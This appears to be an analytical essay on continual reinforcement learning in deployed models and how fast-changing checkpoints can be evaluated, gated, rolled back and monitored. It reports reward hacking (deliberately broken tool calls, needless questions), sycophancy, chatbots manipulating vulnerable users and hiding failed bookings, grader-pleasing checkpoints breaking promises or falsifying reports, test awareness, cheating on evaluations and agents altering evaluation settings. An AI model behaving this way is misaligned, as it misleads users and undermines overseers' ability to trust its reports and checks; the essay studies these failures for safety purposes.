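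People still set the reward, the learning rate, the features that describe a location and how long riders wait before being matched. Azagirre and colleagues rejected deep learning for the value function because they considered it too opaque for such a critical system. With the simpler method, staff can check whether a map of estimated values makes sense, for example whether the high-value area around San Francisco widens when commuters travel. An early version of the algorithm still failed to account for some complexities of the market and recommended a significant number of poor matches.

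Lyft could not evaluate the system with an ordinary A/B test. If half the riders in a city used the new algorithm, it would move drivers to better places, and the other half would also benefit because they share the same drivers. Lyft instead ran a *switchback experiment*, which turns an algorithm on and off for everyone in a region. The design randomly assigns one block of hours to the new or old algorithm and the next block to the other. It swaps them the following week, so that both algorithms run during the same busy periods.

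Most measures took two to three hours to settle after a switch, so each block had to last more than four hours. Analysts also discarded the data from just before and after each switch. This left fewer usable samples per week, and the experiment ran for a month.

The new algorithm reduced the share of requests for which Lyft found no driver by 13%. Riders cancelled 3% less often, and the share of rides with five stars rose by 1%. Lyft used internal models to estimate the added revenue at over $30 million a year, and introduced the algorithm in all its markets in 2021. These results are better evidence than Cursor's A/B results because Azagirre and colleagues explain the design, and because the algorithm was not optimising for ratings or cancellations.

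The experiment evaluated the learning method because nobody could approve each estimate when the estimates change every few seconds. Approving only the method is easier to accept at Lyft because the algorithm just adjusts estimates of drivers' earnings within a fixed formula, so a bad estimate mostly leads to poor matches. An update to a language model's weights, by contrast, can affect almost anything the model does.

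### Three kinds of feedback

Gilbert and colleagues distinguish three kinds of feedback, which they illustrate with an imaginary video app. The app plays a video, and the user either watches to the end or swipes to the next one. *Control feedback* affects what the app does next, while the rule for choosing videos stays the same. *Behavioural feedback* changes that rule, based on how well earlier choices did. *Exogenous feedback* comes from outside the learning system, when people and organisations change in response to the system.

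| Feedback | In the video app | In Composer |
|---|---|---|
| Control | A user skips a football clip, so the app plays a cooking video | A test fails, so Composer edits the code again |
| Behavioural | The app learns that varied topics keep people watching | A training cycle changes the weights |
| Exogenous | Video makers turn to outrage to attract viewers | Programmers give agents longer jobs |

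A designer can plan for control and behavioural feedback, but exogenous feedback occurs whether or not anyone planned for it. Suppose the app's reward is watch time, and a bored user watches three conspiracy videos one evening. The app recommends more of them and the user becomes more interested. A month later, the user regularly watches conspiracy videos, and a model trained on the viewing records learns a stronger preference than the user started with. Meanwhile, video makers see a growing audience and produce more conspiracy videos.

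Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when a person starts watching violent extremist videos and the system then recommends nothing else. The designer didn't write a rule to do this, and the user didn't ask for it.

The *Composer 2 Technical Report* reports that developers increasingly leave long-running commands, data analysis and experiment monitoring to agents. Later versions of Composer may also have to work on projects containing code that earlier versions wrote.

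### Predictions that change what they predict

The theory of *performative prediction* studies models that influence the data they will later learn from. If θ stands for a model's weights and *D*(θ) for the data that people produce when that model is in use, repeated retraining chooses

next θ = the weights with the lowest error on *D*(current θ).

Suppose 20% of the app's users would finish a cooking video if the app never recommended any. The app recommends cooking videos more often when it predicts that more users will finish them, and each percentage point in its prediction raises the real rate by half a point. A prediction of 20% therefore raises the rate to 30%. Retraining raises the prediction to 30%, which raises the rate to 35%, and so on until both settle at 40%. Retraining then changes nothing because the prediction is correct, but the rate is twice what it would be without the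 recommendations.

Gilbert and colleagues warn that success in this theory means making a population highly predictable, which may conflict with other goals. Repeated retraining can also produce much less orderly results than in idealised cases like this one.

The theory assumes that people respond fully before the next update, but habits may take months to change, and a five-hour cycle allows more than 140 versions in a month. If programmers gradually stopped reading the code they accepted, an A/B test between two successive versions would probably miss it, because the users of both versions would have changed in the same way. To detect the change, Cursor would need to follow users over a long period, ideally alongside similar programmers who didn't use Composer.

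### Which decisions people still make

Gilbert and colleagues say that practitioners treat RL as a metaphor for automating the human steps in machine learning. In an ordinary advertising system, a model predicts which advert a user is most likely to click, and people decide how to use the prediction. Engineers who build recommendation systems add rules for variety so that users don't get bored. Thinking of that work as RL suggests that an algorithm could learn the rules too. The metaphor can help a company decide what to automate even before full RL is practical. In 2022, Gilbert and colleagues thought that companies could retrain large models at most once a day, but Cursor's retraining cycle is now almost five times as fast.

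Cursor's loop doesn't need paid raters to score answers, a researcher to pick individual training examples, or anyone to decide each time to retrain the model. If someone approves each release, they have four or five checkpoints a day to consider and can examine only a tiny fraction of the data behind them.

Other decisions move into the reward. In Composer 2's simulated training, for instance, the reward includes a penalty for effort, measured by things like the number of tokens and tool calls. After *x* units of effort, a small additional amount costs

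(1 + *kx*)^(−*q*) per unit.

Staff choose *k* and *q*. With *k* = 1 and *q* = 0.5, the penalty for each additional unit of effort is 1 at the start and 0.1 after 99 units. This pushes the model to finish easy tasks quickly but lets it keep working on hard ones. The staff have to express a general view of users' patience in these two numbers, whereas a human rater could judge whether each answer was worth the wait.

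A badly designed reward can affect every example in a batch and every later version until someone corrects it, while a rater who misjudges an answer affects one training example. Cursor has already had to revise its reward after Composer learned to exploit it. The choice of tests has similarly wide effects. CursorBench comes from the work of Cursor's own engineers, so it is most likely to miss problems in the kinds of programming they rarely do.

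## What rewards drawn from users teach a system

A programmer who asks Composer for a change wants code that works and that colleagues can still maintain next year. Cursor's software can't measure that within a five-hour cycle, but it can record whether the programmer kept the edit and whether the next message was a complaint. These records are useful because they usually agree with what the programmer wants. But training reinforces any behavior that raises the recorded score, including behavior that doesn't help the programmer. For example, Jackson and colleagues mention that a model can improve its score on a measure of code complexity by splitting code into artificially small functions.

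A model trained on live user sessions has more ways to game its reward than one trained in a simulation, because it can exploit a flaw in any of the programs that turn a session into a reward.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Composer reads files and runs commands by calling tools, and it sometimes writes an invalid call. Cursor at first discarded these cases from the training data, so Composer never received a negative reward for them. Composer then learned to write broken calls deliberately, as Jackson and colleagues put it, on tasks where it was likely to fail.

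Suppose success earns +1, failure earns −1, and the model succeeds at a certain kind of task 20% of the time. A real attempt then earns 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average, while a broken call earns 0. Cases with broken calls were discarded, so they could not have reinforced those calls directly. Training probably made broken calls more common by repeatedly lowering the probability of everything else the model tried on those tasks, since probabilities add up to 1.

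Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the example above, a broken call would now earn −1, which is worse than trying. Jackson and colleagues don't say how they found the problem.

The second hack was harder to distinguish from good behaviour. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, so code it didn't write could not count against it. Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. Cursor wants it to ask when a request is ambiguous, but a quirk in the reward meant the incentive to ask never reversed. The share of responses with edits fell steeply. Staff noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilised.

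The arithmetic resembles that of the reward used to train Cursor Tab when to show nothing. If a good edit earns +1, a bad one −1 and a question 0, asking earns more on average than editing whenever the edit has less than a 50% chance of being good. Cursor doesn't disclose how it corrected this, but a small penalty for each question would reduce the incentive to ask. At −0.2 per question, editing would be better whenever its chance of success was above 40%.

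Both rewards treated missing evidence as neutral. The software received no penalty for a discarded session or a session without an edit, although in either case a programmer might still have been waiting for working code.

### Why OpenAI's tests missed the flattery

Composer's hacks made it less useful, whereas many users liked the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. OpenAI had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

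The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data, among other things. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately, but the company believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Suppose a frank answer outscores a flattering one by 4 points, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.5 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the frank answer 2.5 points ahead, so separate tests would not reveal a problem, but all three together put the flattering answer half a point ahead.

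OpenAI tested the combined model on mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. Its safety tests mostly covered harm that a malicious user might do. It also ran an A/B test that measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. That test was poorly suited to catching the problem because it relied partly on the same ratings as the reward.

The expert testers were a more independent check, but none explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more concerned about tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk for a while and was researching emotional reliance, but that research was not yet part of the launch process. The company later said that launching the update was the wrong decision. It had expected the update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance.

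An earlier and shorter account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. A user who wants to quit a job may give an enthusiastic reply a thumbs-up today and regret following it a month later. OpenAI said it would change its feedback methods to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. It also planned to let more users test models before release.

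### Learning which users to manipulate

An average rating can also hide large differences between users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots on ratings from users simulated by other language models. They started mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. After each round, they trained the chatbot on conversations with especially good or bad ratings, then collected new conversations with the updated version, simulating a deployment loop on a small scale.

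| Setting | What led to good ratings | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversation | Support for a harmful wish, such as taking drugs | To encourage the user |
| Booking a trip | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user chose the harmful option and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
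| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To endorse even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. At first, every simulated user gave ratings that rewarded it, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy experiment with such users making up only 2% of the total. A background description implied that these users were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, and that the others made their own decisions.

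The chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the vulnerable 2% of users and gave appropriate advice to nearly everyone else. The two groups preferred different answers, so the chatbot got the most reward by telling them apart. The result also held when the vulnerable users weren't described as gullible.

Such a model is difficult to catch by sampling conversations. A reviewer who reads 50 at random has a 36% chance of seeing none with the vulnerable 2% of users. The chatbot also scored no differently from the original on standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity.

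Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Adding ordinary safety examples, up to 75% of the training data, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy conversations. This is worse than having no effect, because the better scores could reassure a developer. The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but in the booking test the chatbot switched to a subtler deception. It stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded and instead raised doubts about whether the user should travel at all.

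The researchers also let trained models reason in a private scratchpad. The models nearly always justified harmful advice as for the user's own good, even though this reasoning played no part in training. Someone checking the scratchpad for signs of bad intent could therefore find what looked like concern for the user.

These experiments show that a model can learn through ordinary training to identify users who reward harmful advice, if such users exist and leave recognisable clues. They don't show how many real users would reward it, since the researchers wrote the instructions that made the simulated users exploitable. Larger models, including one with 27 billion weights, learned similar behaviour. Williams and colleagues also cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead real annotators about factual and programming questions.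 Annotators should be harder to exploit than users, because a model usually knows nothing about the individual who will rate its answer.

Companies that want to build personal assistants face a difficulty, because a system learns that one customer likes short answers in the same way it learns that another will reward bad advice. Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. That is a much safer use, but testing on typical programmers would show little about what each version had learned.

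### Do real users expose cheating?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but harder to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users trying to get work done are less forgiving, so each attempted hack "essentially becomes a bug report".

The first half of this comparison is too pessimistic about simulations. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes two hacks in simulated training for a later model. In one, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover the details of a deleted function. In the other, it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a software interface. Staff found both hacks with monitoring tools that use AI agents, without waiting for a user to complain.

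The argument about live training depends on the reward capturing what users want, as Jackson and colleagues state. The broken tool calls show what happens when it doesn't. A programmer could see that the task was unfinished, but Cursor's software had discarded that case. In the case of the clarifying questions, Jackson and colleagues credit monitoring and don't say whether complaints played any part.

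Users are good at catching failures they can see and dislike. If Composer breaks a test, the programmer will probably notice and object. But if it adds a security hole that nobody discovers for a year, the edit stays in the project and looks like a success. Flattery is even harder for users to correct, because they see it and reward it.

The GPT-4o episode gives Cursor's claim some support. Within days of the full release, feedback from users helped convince OpenAI's staff that something was wrong. But staff had to interpret that feedback, and an automatic loop might have followed the average rating instead. If 80 users in 100 give flattery a thumbs-up and 20 find it disturbing, the average is still positive. A loop as fast as Cursor's could have completed about 14 updates between Thursday and Sunday, each making the model more flattering.

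### Pleasing the grader

Reward hacking is a bigger problem if it teaches a model to pursue high scores in general than if each hack is a separate trick that staff can remove. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that the effects can spread. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2025 that training on overt reward hacking increased misaligned behaviour on prompts unlike those in the training. In a partial remedy called inoculation prompting, developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so the behaviour that earns reward conflicts less with what they have asked for.

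Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI study *reward-seeking*, in which a model represents the process that scores it, the *grader*, and adjusts its behaviour to what the grader seems to reward. A model can hack a reward without doing this. Composer could have learned, without representing Cursor's scoring software, that broken calls go unpunished on hard tasks.

Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a model that wants to help the user and one that wants a high score behave identically whenever the grader rewards helpfulness. Telling the model in a prompt that the two conflict doesn't settle the matter, since a capable model may recognise the test. Højmark and colleagues instead trained copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one programming style and users preferred another. In the other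 copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The researchers then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and calculated

gap = rate of style A when the grader prefers A and users prefer B − rate of style A when the grader prefers B and users prefer A.

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader over the users. The researchers first checked the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. It mostly identified the right target, although the model trained to please users sometimes still favoured the grader.

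They then tested four checkpoints from a version of OpenAI's o3 RL training run that had no safety training. Averaged over 14 programming tests, the tendency to follow the grader rose during training, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The rise was clear on some tests and uncertain on others. The checkpoints' choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

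Another test was about honesty instead of programming style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a certain editing tool, and then faced a task it could complete only by breaking the promise. In this test, the invented documents put the grader at odds with OpenAI's leadership.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty |
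|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

The odds of a broken promise were about twice as high in the first condition as in the second for the early checkpoint, and about 68 times as high for the late one. The 87% rate was also close to the late checkpoint's rate before it saw any of the documents. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report to regulators, showed the same pattern.

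The 9% is in one way the more worrying figure, because a tester who saw only that condition might conclude that the late checkpoint was fairly honest, when its honesty depended on what it had learned about the grader. However, these checkpoints are not the version of o3 that OpenAI released, and safety training might have changed the result. The invented documents may also have made one authority more persuasive than another, although the researchers tried to balance them.

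Højmark and colleagues also found that reward-seeking was linked to reward hacking. On one style test, the average gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points for OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b and 86 for a version that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. For Kimi K2.5, the model from which Cursor built Composer 2, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. Hacking seems to increase reward-seeking, but by amounts that vary widely between models.

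This tendency does not always appear in a model's written reasoning. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic examined the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8 and found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the written reasoning mentioned grading.

### Why reward-seeking might spread

RL can spread a trait that nobody chose to reward. Suppose 10% of a model's attempts include a guess about what the grader wants, and those attempts succeed 60% of the time, while the others succeed 50% of the time. If each round trains the model to reproduce its successful attempts, the odds that an attempt includes such a guess rise by a fifth per round. After 12 rounds, about half of the attempts include one.

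Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues at four organisations, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring pressures of this kind. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader checks can help in almost any environment, unlike a trick that works only for household tasks.

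*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model. Reward-seeking reasoning that is very rare at the start of training can dominate by the end if the training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies the diversity required by about the same factor.

If this is right, the thousands of environments that Barnett and colleagues recommend for general ability could also teach a general habit of pleasing the grader. The evidence so far is mixed. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the same method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RL, and found no such effect. Olmo may have had too little RL, or too little variety in it, for the tendency to develop. Or the o3 result may reflect something particular to OpenAI's training.

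Good behaviour can spread as well. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models at OpenAI on realistic scenarios that rewarded beneficial traits. Scores improved on dozens of benchmarks, including some in areas outside the training, and the gains persisted under adversarial pressure. This is encouraging evidence that RL doesn't have to make models worse. But a reward-seeking model would also do well on a benchmark if it could tell what the grader rewarded, so higher scores alone can't show whether the training produced a beneficial model or a reward-seeking one.

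### Letting users adjust the reward

Silver and Sutton expect some rewards to be wrong and propose that users correct them as the agent learns. In their plan, a neural network calculates the reward from the agent's interactions with the user and the world. If a user asks to get fitter, the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps. The user then reports how satisfied they are, and training adjusts the network. The agent pursues measurable signals at the lower level, and user feedback at the upper level determines which signals count.

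Rewarding a measured outcome, such as a lower resting heart rate, has an advantage over rewarding each reply with a thumbs-up, because a system can't improve the measurement by complimenting the user. A little human feedback could also guide a great deal of independent learning. Silver and Sutton suggest that signs of human concern could lead to a change in the reward of an agent told to make paperclips before it used up the Earth's resources. They compare this to how people revise the goals they set for each other when they see someone gaming those goals, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

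Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, objected in 2025 that the plan leaves the alignment problem unsolved. One problem is that its upper level has the same weakness as the thumbs-up button. Suppose the person who wants to get fitter hates running. An assistant that praises rest may satisfy them more than one that keeps suggesting a run, and the network could gradually learn to count rest as progress.

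The agent can also affect the feedback meant to correct it. If it pursues paperclips and human concern would change its reward, it can make more paperclips by keeping people unconcerned. Silver and Sutton's correction depends on people seeing the problem in time, and a capable agent could have a reason to prevent that. The booking chatbot had no long-term plan, but it learned a crude version of this when it hid the failed booking.

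The dispute is therefore partly about how much the agent controls what people know. A runner can check a race time without asking the assistant, so a bad reward should be discovered fairly soon. Someone who relies on an assistant for marriage advice has no such measurement, and the advice may change what that person considers a good outcome.

Waiting longer for feedback, as OpenAI proposed, would help account for users' later regret but might also reward systems more for influencing users gradually. Williams and colleagues trained on conversations of up to ten steps and did not see significantly more harm than with one or two. They attribute this to unstable training and expect manipulation to become more effective as long-term RL improves.

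## Testing, approving and reversing a model that keeps changing

A checkpoint that has learned to flatter or cheat can't harm users until somebody releases it, so developers test each one first. But when a company ships a new checkpoint every five hours, as Cursor can, users will usually have a newer version before a thorough evaluation is finished.

### What a pre-release evaluation certifies

An evaluation records how one checkpoint performs on a set of tasks with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. The result is evidence about that combination, so changing the safeguards can make the result out of date even if the weights stay the same. For example, Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that testers at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a way around the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.5. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other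 outside testers had confirmed this, but AISI couldn't properly test the final configuration.

The result also depends on the evaluators' judgement. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of software task, measured by how long a human would take, that it completes in half of its attempts. Sol often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR (2026) got about 11 hours when it counted those attempts as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. It did not consider any of these figures robust, even though it had tested the final checkpoint.

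A good result covers only what the evaluators set out to test. For example, METR (2026) looked at whether Claude Opus 5.5 would greatly speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not try to assess the model's alignment.

### How long outside evaluations take

A five-hour cycle allows up to 33 releases a week. The table compares that pace with some documented evaluation periods. The figures for GPT-4.5, GPT-5, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a list compiled from public documents with AI help and only spot-checked.

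| Model | Evaluator | Documented period | Five-hour cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | AISI | 3 working days | 14 |
| GPT-4.5 (February 2025) | METR | 7 days | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | SecureBio | 8 days | 38 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | METR | 10 business days | 67 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | METR | 3 weeks | 100 |

Under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations, which is long enough for 134 cycles. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) explain in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that evaluators with three weeks or less can often find only obvious weaknesses, because they usually lack time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. But a longer period also gives the developer more time to change the model, so the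 evaluators may be testing a version too different from the one users get.

Publication adds further delay. METR (2026) made its observations about Claude Mythos 5.2 by September 23, using an early snapshot, and published them on November 9. A company on a five-hour cycle could ship about 225 versions between those dates.

If evaluators run full tests only after large updates, they might miss a large change that builds up through small ones. AISI suggests testing a released system again after significant updates, and Charnock and colleagues think basic access might be enough to evaluate a minor update. Both suggestions make sense for companies that release a few large updates a year. In a five-hour loop, however, every update may be minor, so a full test might never be triggered.

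Another approach is to assess the developer at regular intervals instead of assessing each model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over one month, and METR ran a second exercise from August to October. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* covers subjects including a developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could do serious harm without being caught. Conclusions about a company's monitoring may still hold after a checkpoint is replaced, but users can't tell from them whether the latest version is safe.

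### How small losses add up

For most checkpoints in a fast loop, then, the main safeguard before release is an automated gate. Suppose a gate gives each new version 1,000 tasks, and the current version passes 70% of them. Chance alone makes the measured pass rate vary, with a standard error of

√(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 1.45 percentage points.

The difference between two independent runs has a larger standard error, √2 × 1.45, or about 2.05 points. At the usual 95% confidence level, two versions must differ by 1.96 × 2.05, or about 4 points, before a tester can distinguish the difference from noise.

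If each release is really 0.3 points worse than the last (three more failures per 1,000 tasks), a gate that blocks only measured drops of more than 4 points will pass it about 96.5% of the time. The gate would pass a release just as good as the last one 97.5% of the time, so its results barely distinguish the two cases. After 33 releases, the model has lost 9.9 points and passes about 60% of tasks. Over that week, the gate would raise about one alarm whether or not the model was getting worse, so an occasional alarm wouldn't reveal the drift.

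A finding of "no significant regression" is weaker reassurance than it sounds. OpenAI reported that in most categories of disallowed content, GPT-5.5's regressions from its predecessor were not statistically significant. That is reasonable to report for a single release, but it means only that chance could explain the losses. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing evaluations, a 2-point gap is often small enough to be noise, even on a few thousand items.

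A steady loss is the worst case. If each release were equally likely to be 0.3 points better or worse, the changes would mostly cancel out, and the typical net change after 33 releases would be about 1.7 points. But an RL loop with a flawed reward pushes the model in the same direction every time, as when Composer learned to make fewer and fewer edits.

### Comparing with a fixed version

The simplest remedy is to keep one well-tested version and compare every new checkpoint with it. In the example, the accumulated loss passes 4 points at the 14th release, after about three days. The gate then has roughly an even chance of catching the loss, and the chance rises with each release after that.

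A comparison is more sensitive when it is paired, meaning that both versions attempt the same tasks and the tester looks at those on which their results differ. Suppose the new version fails 60 tasks that the old one passed, and passes 40 that the old one failed. The pass rate has fallen by only 2 points, which looks like noise if the tester compares only the totals. But if the versions were equally good, each of the 100 changed results would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and 60 or more losses would occur less than 3% of the time.

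*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) detects small losses of accuracy with a one-sided form of McNemar's test, which compares two models' answers to the same questions. It also notes that answers often flip even when the model hasn't changed, so the number of flips alone proves little. Running each task several times and averaging the results reduces that noise. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) finds that combining this pairing with averaging can detect differences several times smaller.

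If a tenth of the results change between versions, even a paired test would need about 43,000 tasks to have a 50% chance of detecting a 0.3-point loss in one release. The fixed reference therefore remains necessary.

A stricter gate would also require the data to rule out a loss larger than some limit, rather than passing any release unless the data show a loss. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) sets such limits in advance, and checks its method by comparing two samples from the same model, so any drift it detects must be a false positive. The limit should apply to the total change since the reference version, because several 0.3-point losses could each satisfy a 1-point limit but together exceed it.

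### Which earlier version should count?

Statisticians call this problem *bio-creep* in drug trials. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, a series of approvals can end with a drug much worse than the first. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied the same risk for medical software that learns from new patients, in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*.

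In one simulation, a diagnostic program had two scores, one for detecting disease and one for correctly clearing healthy patients. Each update lowered one score by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the scores alternated between falling and rising, so every two updates lowered both by 1.25 points. Each update still met the standard for approval, which required that at least one score improve and neither fall by more than 5 points. A policy that compared each update only with the last approved version let both scores fall well below where they had started.

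A fixed reference has the opposite weakness. In another simulation, the proposed versions improved for 15 rounds and then alternated between ten rounds of decline and ten of improvement. The policy that compared them only with the original did worst, and behaved much like a policy of approving everything, because the model had improved so much that even a badly deteriorated version could beat the original.

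Feng and colleagues had more success with a policy that required an update to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far. It also limited the expected number of bad approvals to 0.2 in any 15 rounds. If that allowance is divided equally, each round can have a little over a 1% chance of a bad approval, so an update needs stronger evidence to pass than it would in a single test. In the simulation with alternating decline and improvement, however, the less strict comparison with the last version gave better average performance, because it approved good updates more readily.

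These guarantees assume that the patients and the data stay much the same. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) notes that the guarantees fail when the data change over time. If the ranking of versions keeps shifting with conditions, it is hard even to say which approvals were mistakes. This is a problem for continual learning, because a changing world is the main reason to update the model so often.

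### What a stable score can hide

Comparing versions of a model won't reveal a change in something the test tasks don't measure. OpenAI's tests missed GPT-4o's flattery for this reason. Averaging results over all users would also hide the problem if a chatbot gave harmful advice to 2% of them.

A test also becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a company screens dozens of checkpoints a week on the same 1,000 tasks, some will pass because they happen to suit those tasks. New tasks avoid this, but scores on them can't be compared with the old ones, so the company has to keep the reference version in working order and run it on the new tasks too.

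A model may also recognise that it is being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses Anthropic's automated audits of Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43% of the transcripts, signs inside the model linked awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic said little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A better score could therefore mean that the model behaves better or that it has become better at spotting tests.

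Gradual comparisons can also make people slow to recognise an important threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the next threshold for biological risk, but doubted that looking for modest improvements would predict a sudden jump.

The gate itself also has to be out of the model's reach, and in July 2026 AI agents at OpenAI altered evaluation settings.

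### Staged release

In a staged release, perhaps 1% of users get the new checkpoint first. This can catch failures that users notice and react to quickly, such as broken code or needless refusals. The speed of detection depends on traffic and on how common the problem is. If the new version raises the share of sessions with a complaint from 10% to 11%, a company needs about 15,000 sessions with each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise. With 1% of users on the new version, that takes about 1.5 million sessions in all. If a harm doubles from one session in 100,000 to two, the company needs more than 2 million sessions with each version.

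A popular product may collect the first amount within hours, but some harms, such as hidden security holes, take months to surface.

A developer can partly test how a new model will behave after release without exposing anyone to it. Before releasing GPT-5.5, OpenAI took recent conversations with the previous model, removed identifying details, had GPT-5.5 write a new final reply to each, and used software to label the results. This tests the model on realistic requests, but it doesn't show how users would have responded to the new replies or how the conversations would have continued.

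Tests before release and trials with real users can also give different results. For GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI found a statistically insignificant regression in a test of emotional reliance, but saw no increase in undesirable replies during its online experiment. It released the model and said it would keep monitoring and investigate the differences between the two kinds of test.

### Fallback versions and rollback

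Rollback replaces a faulty model with a saved one. OpenAI took about 24 hours to roll back GPT-4o, and its staff already knew which release had caused the problem. In a fast loop, somebody who notices a fault after three days has to consider about 14 releases. If the company has saved them all, staff can find the first faulty one in at most four tests by testing the middle release, then the middle of whichever half must contain the fault, and so on. This works for a fault that appears suddenly, but gradual drift has no first faulty version, so staff would have to decide how much loss is too much.

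Behdin and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback policy, but this saved version also needs regular testing because it will perform worse as software libraries and users' needs change. If a company hasn't tested its fallback for six months, switching to it may replace a known fault with unknown ones. If a system has learned separately for each customer, going back to an old version also erases the useful things it learned about them.

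Rollback restores only the model's earlier weights. It can't remove a security hole from code that a programmer has already shipped, recall an email that an agent sent, or make leaked data private again. It also can't restore the job of someone who quit on a flattering chatbot's advice. The faulty version's conversations stay in the training data, and unless staff find and remove them, the next round of training may teach the restored model the same fault.

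For these reasons, reversibility has to come partly from limits on what the system can do. If an agent proposes a change and a programmer merges it a day later, a rollback within that day can still prevent the harm, which isn't possible if the agent deploys the change itself.

### Limits on each update

Developers can restrict how much one update changes the model, as GRPO's two limits do. Such limits act during training, before any user sees the result, and they are good at preventing abrupt changes.

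Limits on the size of each update don't stop a long series of small steps in one direction. A limit on the total distance from a well-tested version would stop them, if staff changed the version used as the reference only after a full evaluation. The model could then learn quickly within a restricted range while outside evaluators spent two weeks testing the version at its centre. But the limit would also block large improvements until the next evaluation.

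A small change in probabilities can also cause a large change in behaviour. In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, about 4% of tokens accounted for most of RL's improvement to a model's mathematical ability. Changing a few decisions could do as much damage, for example if it affected when an agent asks permission before deleting files. So these limits reduce the testing each update needs, but they can't replace it.

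### Automated monitors and human review

A monitor is a program, often another language model, that checks sessions and flags suspicious ones for people to read. It can check every session and work within seconds. OpenAI says it monitors the full record of what GPT-6 Astra and similar models do inside the company, including their written reasoning. OpenAI has also introduced an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it, which matters because an internal agent can do damage before any public release.

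Suppose a product has a million sessions a day, of which 100 involve serious misbehaviour. A monitor catches 90 of them but also flags 1% of the harmless sessions, or about 10,000. Reviewers who can read 200 sessions a day will find about two real cases a day if they read flagged sessions, but only one every 50 days if they choose sessions at random. With the monitor they find about 90 times as many real cases, though more than 99% of what they read is a false alarm. They also need to read some sessions that the monitor passed, to find out what it misses.

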